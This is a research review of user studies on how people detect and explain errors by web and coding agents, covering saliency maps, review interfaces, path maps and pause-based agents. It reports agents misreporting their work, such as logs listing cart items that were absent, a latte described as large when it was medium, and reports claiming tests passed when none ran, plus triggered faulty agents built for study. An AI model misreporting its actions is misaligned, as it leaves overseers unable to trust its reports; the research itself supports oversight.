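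Participants firmly rejected classifiers with reset weights or mislabelled training data, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a classifier that relied on the background. Most noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they gave it a median rating of 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with the third. As with a booking summary, participants found it easier to act on a wrong result than on a strange explanation.

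Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it helped to warn people which false cues a classifier might rely on. They warned one group of the 200 participants. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on a false cue.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
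| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The saliency map made people more doubtful of the classifier but did not lead them to reject it, even when they knew what to look for. Only the concept scores led people to reject it, and only when they had been warned. These scores measure how much a classifier depends on something a person names, such as stripes, so people can use them to test a cue they already suspect. Saliency maps also raised false alarms in the researchers' automatic tests by highlighting a visible cue in classifiers that did not rely on it.

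*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown false cues. However, its evidence comes from an automatic measure, and people may not notice a difference that software can detect.

### Reviews and newer studies

Later work mostly confirms these mixed results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance but often made no difference or made it worse. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers, than when they had to classify the image themselves. When people were judging the AI, the maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, which is mildly encouraging for a display meant to explain failures. The choice of saliency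 method had surprisingly little effect.

Some newer studies still measure opinions instead of performance. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust a classifier. Such ratings cannot show whether the maps help people find faults, and Müller notes that maps have often raised trust without improving results.

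Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether software, rather than users, could detect errors from saliency maps. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two X-ray classifiers and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the classifier's own confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC. For one classifier, concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer at hospitals in Vietnam, so a rule learned at one location misled at the other. The measure is coarse because a map can be bright inside the chest and still miss the disease.

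When the same classifier missed a disease, its map was usually more concentrated than when it correctly found nothing. Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a near miss, with evidence that was strong but not quite strong enough. If a web agent almost pressed the right "+", its map might show a similar bright spot. But the X-ray classifier's score already revealed the near misses, and a web agent's candidate scores, where they exist, would probably do the same.

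None of these studies showed users an attention map from a web agent. They used games and photographs, so applying their findings to web agents is an inference.

### Letting users ask for examples

A saliency map shows people what its designer chose to show. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) instead let people search recordings of an agent driving a simulated car on a motorway. Users chose a start, an end and a condition from menus to form a query, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the system returned matching video clips. In a first study, 40 people without training in AI mostly matched queries to the right clips and descriptions.

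The researchers then built faulty agents that drove normally until a particular situation changed their behavior. One, for example, began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first guess about the colliding agent, and four of them got closer to the right answer. Only one person in the other group revised a guess, and the new guess was worse. Three of the five replaced the correct explanation with a vaguer one, and people in this group complained that they could not find clips to test their ideas.

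The sample is tiny, and the comparison was with selected videos, not saliency maps. Still, the result fits the Whyline's success in letting programmers ask their own questions. A developer with many recorded runs could use a similar tool to find every time an agent opened a passenger panel and check whether it always pressed the lower "+". That would expose a pattern without claiming anything about what the agent considered. A user with one failed booking would have too few recordings to search.

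### When maps helped, and the missed button

In the clearest successes, people already suspected a particular fault or could easily recognise one, they had something to compare the map with, and the fault had a visible location. The studies did not vary these conditions one by one, so the effect of each is uncertain.

Users who notice the wrong passenger count on Booking.com know to check the "+" beside Adults. If they get a flight that isn't the cheapest, though, they have no reason to suspect that an unopened list of airlines is the cause. The 2022 experiment with warnings suggests that even knowing what to suspect may not be enough to find the error.

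The Breakout maps were easier to read because students saw the cheating agent beside an honest one. A user with a single failed run has no such comparison, but a system like ReUseIt, which attempts each task several times, could show the same step from a successful run. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) suggests building the comparison into the map, so that it shows why a model chose one option over another. For the wrong click, the map would show what favoured the "+" beside Children over the "+" beside Adults, instead of everything connected with passengers.

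The booking error does not fit the condition about location well, because the two "+" buttons are almost in the same place. Snow behind a wolf and hint pixels at the edge of a screen are far from the part of the image the model should use. A map would work better if a cookie notice or an advert had caused the agent's error.

Most of the successes also involved a bright spot that should not have been there, whereas a button the agent overlooked would show up dark. A user who knew the page well enough to notice this, as the researchers noticed the ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, would probably see the mistake from the screenshot and the marked click without the map.

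## What user studies of computer-use agents found

Nobody has tested whether highlighting the elements a web agent considered helps its users. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people reviewed an agent's work through other displays. A display could help people notice wrong results or actions, identify the cause of an error, or trust the agent appropriately. Most of the studies measured error detection and trust, but hardly any checked whether people's explanations of errors were correct.

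### Errors people missed in the standard interface

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, the system used in the Booking.com run. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents.

In the first study, participants used the standard interface, which shows the agent's plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots and a live view of the browser. They ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a cart, saving every tuna appetiser from a recipe site to a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium question.

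Many of these errors came from something the agent had skipped or assumed. On the recipe site, it usually failed to scroll through the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. In six aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

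The agent's own account also misled people. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some examined the record only if the answer seemed odd. They found the record long and repetitive. Five asked for elements on the screenshots to be highlighted or annotated, which resembles the request in the ReUseIt study. It is unclear whether they wanted to see what the agent had considered or just where to look.

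Participants did not always correct the errors they noticed. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a written explanation of the answer, with citations linking phrases to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. All three led to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted in yellow, and users could still see the full record.

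Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished runs on web research questions. They judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct one. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Right judgements on wrong answers | Right judgements on correct answers | Average time |
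|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

The results favour the list of requirements and assumptions, but the evidence is weak. Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. On the wrong answers, each display led the next by only three correct judgements. After the study had begun but before they analysed the results, the researchers decided to also accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks.

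People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others felt reassured because the display contained evidence for each point they could think of. Showing which elements the agent considered could have the same effect, because an agent that looked at all the sensible buttons would seem careful even if it pressed the wrong one.

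Information about the agent's process helped some participants. One rejected a wrong answer and explained the error after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

The list of requirements showed the least about the process, and some participants found it confusing for that reason. Participants consulted the full record eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This extra checking may partly explain why they were more accurate with the list. On average, they liked the list best, slightly more than the citations. They liked the full Magentic-UI record least, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

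### More confidence without more errors caught

The third study compared the standard interface with a new one that combined the most useful features. The new interface kept the full record and highlighted parts of its text and screenshots. It also listed the requirements and assumptions, with a green tick for a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark for an unknown and a red cross for a contradiction. Users could click any of these to see the evidence.

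Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs by GPT-5, four with each interface. Half of GPT-5's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run, could search the web freely and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Participants correctly judged whether an answer was right in 35 of 48 judgements (72.9%) with the standard interface and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that the new interface did not help these participants find more errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference came from the correct answers, which participants rejected twice with the standard interface and never with the new one.

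Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with the usual spread of the individual values:

g = (average with new interface − average with standard interface) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 with the standard interface and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference, 1.18, by a standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88. Multiplying that by about 0.96, to correct for the small sample of 11 ratings per interface, gives a g of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the new interface had the lower average.

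| Measure | Standard interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, errors caught | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence, correct answers accepted | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

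The intervals are very wide. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the interval runs from a large saving to a slight delay. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 22 ratings came from different people, when only twelve took part.

The confidence ratings still suggest that users of the new interface trusted wrong answers too much. When people using the standard interface accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 5.0 if the answer was correct and 3.6 if it was wrong, so feeling unsure gave them some reason to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped users tell correct answers from wrong ones.

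The researchers suggest that the ticks may be partly responsible. They made the highlights and ticks by hand from the agent's account of the run, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. One participant said the tick made the system look completely certain.

A product would have to generate these annotations automatically, which could introduce more mistakes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark for part of this task. It tests whether monitoring systems can identify important choices an agent made without telling the user, such as assumptions about an incomplete request, and point to the evidence.

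### How these displays differ from one of considered elements

The highlights in the third study marked evidence for an answer, such as a price on a ticket page. The researchers chose the highlights after the run for their relevance to a requirement or an assumption. Liu and colleagues propose marking the elements that the agent considered before each action, whether or not they matter to the final answer.

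On Booking.com, the interface from the third study might show the requirement "two adults" with a red cross and a link to the passenger count, which would help the user find the error. A display of considered elements would mark the "+" buttons, which might help explain the error once the user knew about it. The third study therefore provides little evidence about the proposal's main purpose. Participants wrote why they thought an answer was right or wrong, but the researchers did not score whether they had identified the cause.

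Participants in the study caught no more errors with the highlights than without them, even though people had hand-picked the highlights for relevance. Highlights that software derives from attention weights or candidate scores would probably be less relevant, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. However, many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that would appear when people check less thoroughly, as several said they would in everyday life.

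Showing users which elements the agent considered might meet a need that the new interface did not. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A record of the pages and sections the agent had loaded would help users check this, and software could produce it without inferring what the model had considered.

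### Working out why an agent misbehaved

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying explanation, because its participants had to improve an agent after watching it run. The researchers built AgentUXlab, a tool that lets people design, without writing code, how an agent communicates with its user. Fourteen employees of a technology company spent 30 minutes using it to design an agent for a coffee chain's website.

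Participants chose whether the agent showed the name of each action, a description of it or the reasoning behind it. They could also have the tool mark each page element for five seconds before the agent used it. A debugging view also showed the agent's inputs, including the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

Many participants missed quick actions even though they were watching closely. One expected a single item in the cart and found four. Another had turned off the marks on the page and did not realise the agent had added four croissants. A third said the marks made it easy to see what the agent was clicking. These findings modestly support marking the element an agent is about to use, but the tool did not mark the alternatives.

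When something went wrong, most participants relied on the agent's reasoning, which was sometimes false. In one run, the agent put a medium latte in the cart and wrote that it had added a large one. Someone who trusted that text would have missed the error and had no reason to look for an explanation.

Six participants found the contents of the debugging view hard to interpret. One mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Most users will not be able to read raw saved inputs, so any display that relies on them has this problem. A display could instead let the user select a button and then show whether it was in the input.

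In several runs, the agent offered only a few items in a drop-down menu. Only one participant worked out that this happened because the agent was limited to what was visible in its browser window and restricted further by its instructions for the menu tool. Marking the elements in the agent's input might have shown the other participants the window limit, but it would not have revealed the instructions, which were not on the page.

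Participants also struggled to follow the web page and the chat panel at the same time. Seven paused the agent to keep up, and another ignored the chat. One found the reasoning useful after a decision but confusing while the agent was working. These difficulties are another reason to show explanations only on request. However, the study had no comparison group, and Liang and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for later work to test.

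People who read only an agent's final report get even less information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the recorded actions in 5,115 sessions with coding agents. The average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Some reports also stated that all tests had passed when the log contained no test.

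The reports could mislead someone looking for the cause of an error. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than its actions. If web agents behave the same way, the Booking.com agent might report that it had set the number of adults as planned when it had not, and the user would look for the fault elsewhere.

The share of actions missing from a report was also a poor predictor of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. It was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they did.

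### Involving users in the agent's work

Another way to encourage appropriate trust is to involve users in the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and called simulated services instead of operating web pages, so the results apply only loosely to current web agents.

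The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. For each plan, the researchers gave a score for calibrated trust:

- 1 if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a faulty one
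- 0 if the person distrusted a good plan or trusted a faulty one

The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Three of the six original plans were good, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 0.50. Most people came close to doing that. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each faulty one. He and colleagues suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

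This measure is somewhat unfair to the participants. The researchers classed the credit card plan as faulty, but it led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the currency task was faulty because one step contained two transactions and the system could perform only one action per step, a rule that a user could easily overlook.

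The same score for the execution is more convincing because it depends on whether the result was correct. Group averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.66, with no significant difference. Taking part in the work did not make people better at judging when to trust it.

User involvement sometimes improved the result. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Its success rate was 6% when it worked alone and 23% when people could correct its actions but not its plan. In the alarm task, however, the original plan was correct and some people made it worse. Success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

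People who took part in planning or execution were also less confident in that stage. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, the new interface made people more confident overall. Neither group was clearly better at telling correct results from wrong ones, so average confidence is a poor measure of whether a display supports appropriate trust.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to intervene once a problem was visible did not improve as much.

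Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. This is a reason not to mark the elements an agent considered in the same way at every step, because the marks would not distinguish a risky click from a routine one. If the agent scores its candidates, a warning based on low scores might make the risky click stand out.

### Errors that cause no visible failure

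In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how much people depend on visible signs of failure. Their 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

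Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. Seeing the results of that round did not make their confidence a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect in the second.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. In an interface, asking users what they have checked might therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into the repair.

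Beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For web agents, this suggests that knowing how a booking site works may help users more than having used agents before.

Some people missed the hidden defects because they ran general checks that could not reveal them. Others had evidence of the defect in front of them but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues count a success only when someone also repaired the code, so their main figures do not separate finding an error from explaining it. But the cases of misread evidence show that users can reach the wrong explanation even when a display contains the right information.

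A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people.

An option the agent overlooked on a web page, such as the unopened list of extra airlines, is often a hidden defect of this kind. A display of the elements the agent considered would not help if users had to ask for it, because they would have no reason to do so.

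## Showing the options the agent did not take

A display could show alternatives by default, such as flights the agent passed over, filters it left alone or other ways to read the request. One participant in the ReUseIt study wanted something similar and asked to see the agent's "inactions".

### Why this rather than that

A contrastive explanation gives the reason something happened (the fact) instead of what a person expected (the foil). In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology and concludes that people want contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil.

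The foil determines which answers are useful. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is also a reason to do that. Similarly, on Booking.com, "The agent needed to change the number of passengers" is a reason to press either "+" button, so it doesn't explain why the agent pressed the one beside Children.

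Contrastive explanations can also be shorter because they leave out whatever the two options share. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee. The full explanation of why it took its own staff card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of someone else's has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own. In a user study, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive explanations. But explanations brought no clear benefit overall, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none.

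Winikoff's agent can answer accurately because its goals, options and preferences are written out as a tree, and software can find the branch where the two options diverge. A web agent has no such tree. If it has scores for candidate actions, they could at least supply an alternative to compare with the chosen action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) proposes requiring the model that explains an agent's action to compare that action with the next-best one, but does not test the idea. The user may also have a different alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the alternative should reflect the person's own reasoning, which favours letting users point to the button they expected the agent to choose.

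### Running the alternative

Planning software can answer a contrastive question (why one choice was made rather than another) by making the other choice and comparing the results. *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning* (Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to visit five places connected by one-way links. Its plan goes from place 2 to place 1 and straight back, which looks wasteful. If the user asks why it goes back, the software forbids that move and plans again. The new plan takes 20.81 units of time, compared with 19.80 for the original, so the detour saves time. If the user asks why the robot went from place 2 to place 5 rather than place 4, the software finds that no plan works, because no link leads out of place 4.

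In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions, of which 151 were contrastive. Participants most often asked why a plan included an action at all (75 questions). They asked why it used one action instead of another 35 times, and why it left an action out only 17 times. People seem to ask mostly about the actions they can see, which is a reason to show the ones left out by default.

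These comparisons don't show how the planner searched for its plan, as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge. Miller distinguishes justifying a decision, which means showing why it is good, from explaining how the system made it. Running the alternative can justify a decision without explaining it. It can also show that the decision was poor. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, forcing a different choice sometimes led to a better plan.

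### One analysis or several

The most direct test of showing users the alternatives an AI agent did not take comes from data analysis. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) begins with a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. Some of the children live elsewhere, so the class has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The answer was valid for the request as written but wrong for this teacher, who would probably have noticed the problem if the agent had also listed the price for non-residents. After an agent finishes, an agentic path map shows other choices the agent could have made and the result of each.

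The researchers tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning fights. Analysts can reach opposite answers through reasonable decisions, such as which other factors to adjust for. For each question, an agent called DataVoyager carried out nine analyses that experts had specified, and the results ranged from negative to positive.

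Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis always had the lowest or highest result. For the other question, half the participants saw all nine analyses and half saw the three with the lowest, middle and highest results. Everyone gave an estimate and a range of plausible values before and after seeing the results.

The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the result they are shown:

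weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

For example, if someone expects a flight to cost $200, sees a price of $300 and then estimates $275, the weight is 75/100, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. For participants who saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight using the extreme result that the estimate had moved towards.

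The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.20 (−0.74 to 0.34) |
| Distance of final estimate from the middle result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.24 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| Width of the plausible range | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 0.03 (−0.40 to 0.44) |
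| Reviewing time | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 0.18 (−0.42 to 0.74) |
| Mental load from the task | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 (−0.36 to 0.78) |
| Mental load from the display | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.08 (−0.47 to 0.68) |
| Effort that helps learning | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | −0.14 (−0.75 to 0.43) |

People who saw several analyses relied less on extreme results and ended closer to the middle one. They also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing and found the work harder. The ranges they considered plausible barely widened, although they had seen results that differed on the direction of the effect.

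The design probably exaggerates the benefit. The single analysis was always an extreme one, whereas an agent working alone would often return something nearer the middle. Everyone who saw several analyses also saw the middle result, so the shift in their estimates towards it is unsurprising. The middle result is also not necessarily the right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat an extreme conclusion as misleading because it ignores the other reasonable analyses.

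The evidence that people don't come up with alternatives themselves is more straightforward. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific factor or statistical model. Ten more wanted to change the factors or the model but did not say how.

However, seeing several results brought a new risk. Four participants looked for the single "correct" analysis, and one of them chose the one that best matched their existing beliefs. A traveller comparing hotels could likewise pick the assumptions that make a favourite look cheapest.

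### Possible options and considered options

The nine analyses were paths that an agent could validly have taken. Experts wrote them and the researchers told DataVoyager to run each one, so it did not weigh them and reject eight. The maps therefore don't show what the agent considered.

The alternatives can still help, because users often need to know whether the result depends on a choice the agent made for them. A teacher who sees that the ticket price depends on residency can check where the children live, regardless of what happened inside the model. Software also runs each alternative to get its result, so the display doesn't rely on attention weights or the agent's stated reasons. Fok and Weld make a similar prediction about mazes with several exits, but the path-map study doesn't settle it because the study's questions had no single right answer.

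*Atlas* (2026) comes closer to showing a consideration set. It presents the record of a long agent run so that users can see directions the agent considered but did not pursue. Participants found these hard to locate in an ordinary linear record. Every participant preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Eight treated the abandoned paths as a list of possibilities they could return to, and one liked seeing "something that the agent thought about doing but didn't do".

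That is almost exactly what the ReUseIt participant asked for, but this kind of record contains only what the agent wrote down. An accurate label would be "other possible choices" for a path map and "options the agent mentioned" for a display like Atlas.

### Choosing while the agent works

Users can also see the options before the agent commits to one. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first gave eight people a spreadsheet agent that described each of its steps. One participant noted that the agent did not explain why it had chosen one option over the others. All eight wanted help working out what to question or what else to try. Five hesitated to change a step because they could not predict how the change would affect later steps.

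The researchers then built PISTA, an agent that pauses after each important change, explains it, and suggests questions and alternatives. If the user alters a step that later steps depend on, PISTA redoes those steps in a new branch and keeps the original for comparison. Of the features the researchers counted, branching was used by the most people, 15 of the 16 who tested PISTA. This may be partly because PISTA creates a branch automatically after such an edit. Branching lets the user try another option and see what happens, but it doesn't reveal why the agent chose the original one.

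Participants completed about as much of the work with PISTA (53%) as with a version that had none of these features (50%). When they later explained what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA, compared with 2.94 after using the other version. Sabouri and colleagues counted mentions of things such as formulas and mechanisms, so the score measures an explanation's detail rather than its accuracy. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which would be a problem whenever the agent was wrong.

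Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied the same issue on websites with blind and low-vision users, who often cannot see what an agent has passed over. Four people used a web agent for a week and made 576 requests that it could in principle carry out. The agent reported finishing 484 of them but did only 189 correctly. Of the others, 182 left something open, and in 75 of those, several options fitted equally well. When one user asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their ratings.

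In 95% of the cases with several valid options, participants interviewed about a small selection of tasks had not realised there was more than one. Both this result and the path-map study indicate that people rarely think of an alternative unless they are shown it.

Morae is a web agent that pauses when it finds a choice of this kind. At each step, the model works through questions such as whether more than one item matches the request. If so, it collects the details the user needs, then pauses and offers the options in a form that works with a screen reader. In a test on 256 tasks, 59.7% of its pauses were correct, and it made 69.8% of the pauses it should have made. It succeeded more often than OpenAI's Operator on tasks that needed a pause (65.6% against 50.8%) but less often on tasks that did not (44.8% against 55.5%). Morae ran on GPT-4o, and newer models would probably be better at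 judging when to pause.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried both agents. They made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences with Morae and 2.98 with Operator. Morae took longer, at 129 seconds compared with 87, but all ten preferred it. The pauses may not account for the whole difference, because Morae also played a sound for each action, and Operator ran in a remote browser that participants could not check with their own screen readers.

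### How many options to show

The path-map study tentatively supports starting with about three options. The intervals comparing nine options with three are wide enough to include a moderate benefit or harm from showing nine. The researchers also knew all nine results when they picked the lowest, middle and highest, whereas an agent would have to run many paths to find out which three to show. The number of paths multiplies with each choice, so five choices with three options each give 3⁵, or 243, paths.

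A display could show only the choices that change the result. If including nearby airports lowers the fare by $80 and a different departure time makes no difference, the display needs to show only the airport choice. Participants in the path-map study also asked for filters and a simpler first view, and two wanted the agent to indicate which option it preferred.

The best time to show options depends on whether the user can undo the action. An agent can compare three flights and present them when it has finished, but it can't book all three to see which is best. Before a payment, a pause like Morae's is safer. Pausing at every open choice would be tiresome, and one Morae participant who was comfortable letting the agent proceed suggested that users set how often it stops.

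### Alternatives and missed buttons

These results only partly apply to the Booking.com error. The aquarium had two valid prices, but the request for two adults had only one correct passenger count. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that other approaches work better when only one result is valid. Software could still click each "+" button and show that one gives two adults and the other gives one adult and one child. This would reveal the mistake, as a booking summary would, but it wouldn't show what caused it.

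The approach suits the overlooked list of extra airlines better, because a path that opens the list might lead to a cheaper flight. But something has to propose that path. Experts supplied the alternatives in the path-map study, and Morae can offer only options that its own model recognises. An agent that missed a button is unlikely to suggest using it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examined runs in which agents came across a solution to their task and did not use it. In their written reasoning, the agents generally carried on as if the solution were not there, rather than rejecting it as suspicious or inferior.

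Ordinary software could fill part of this gap by comparing the controls on the page with the log of the agent's clicks. It could report, for example, that the agent never opened "Show more airlines". Most pages have too many unused controls to list, so a second model would have to pick the few that might change the answer, and it could also overlook "Show more airlines".
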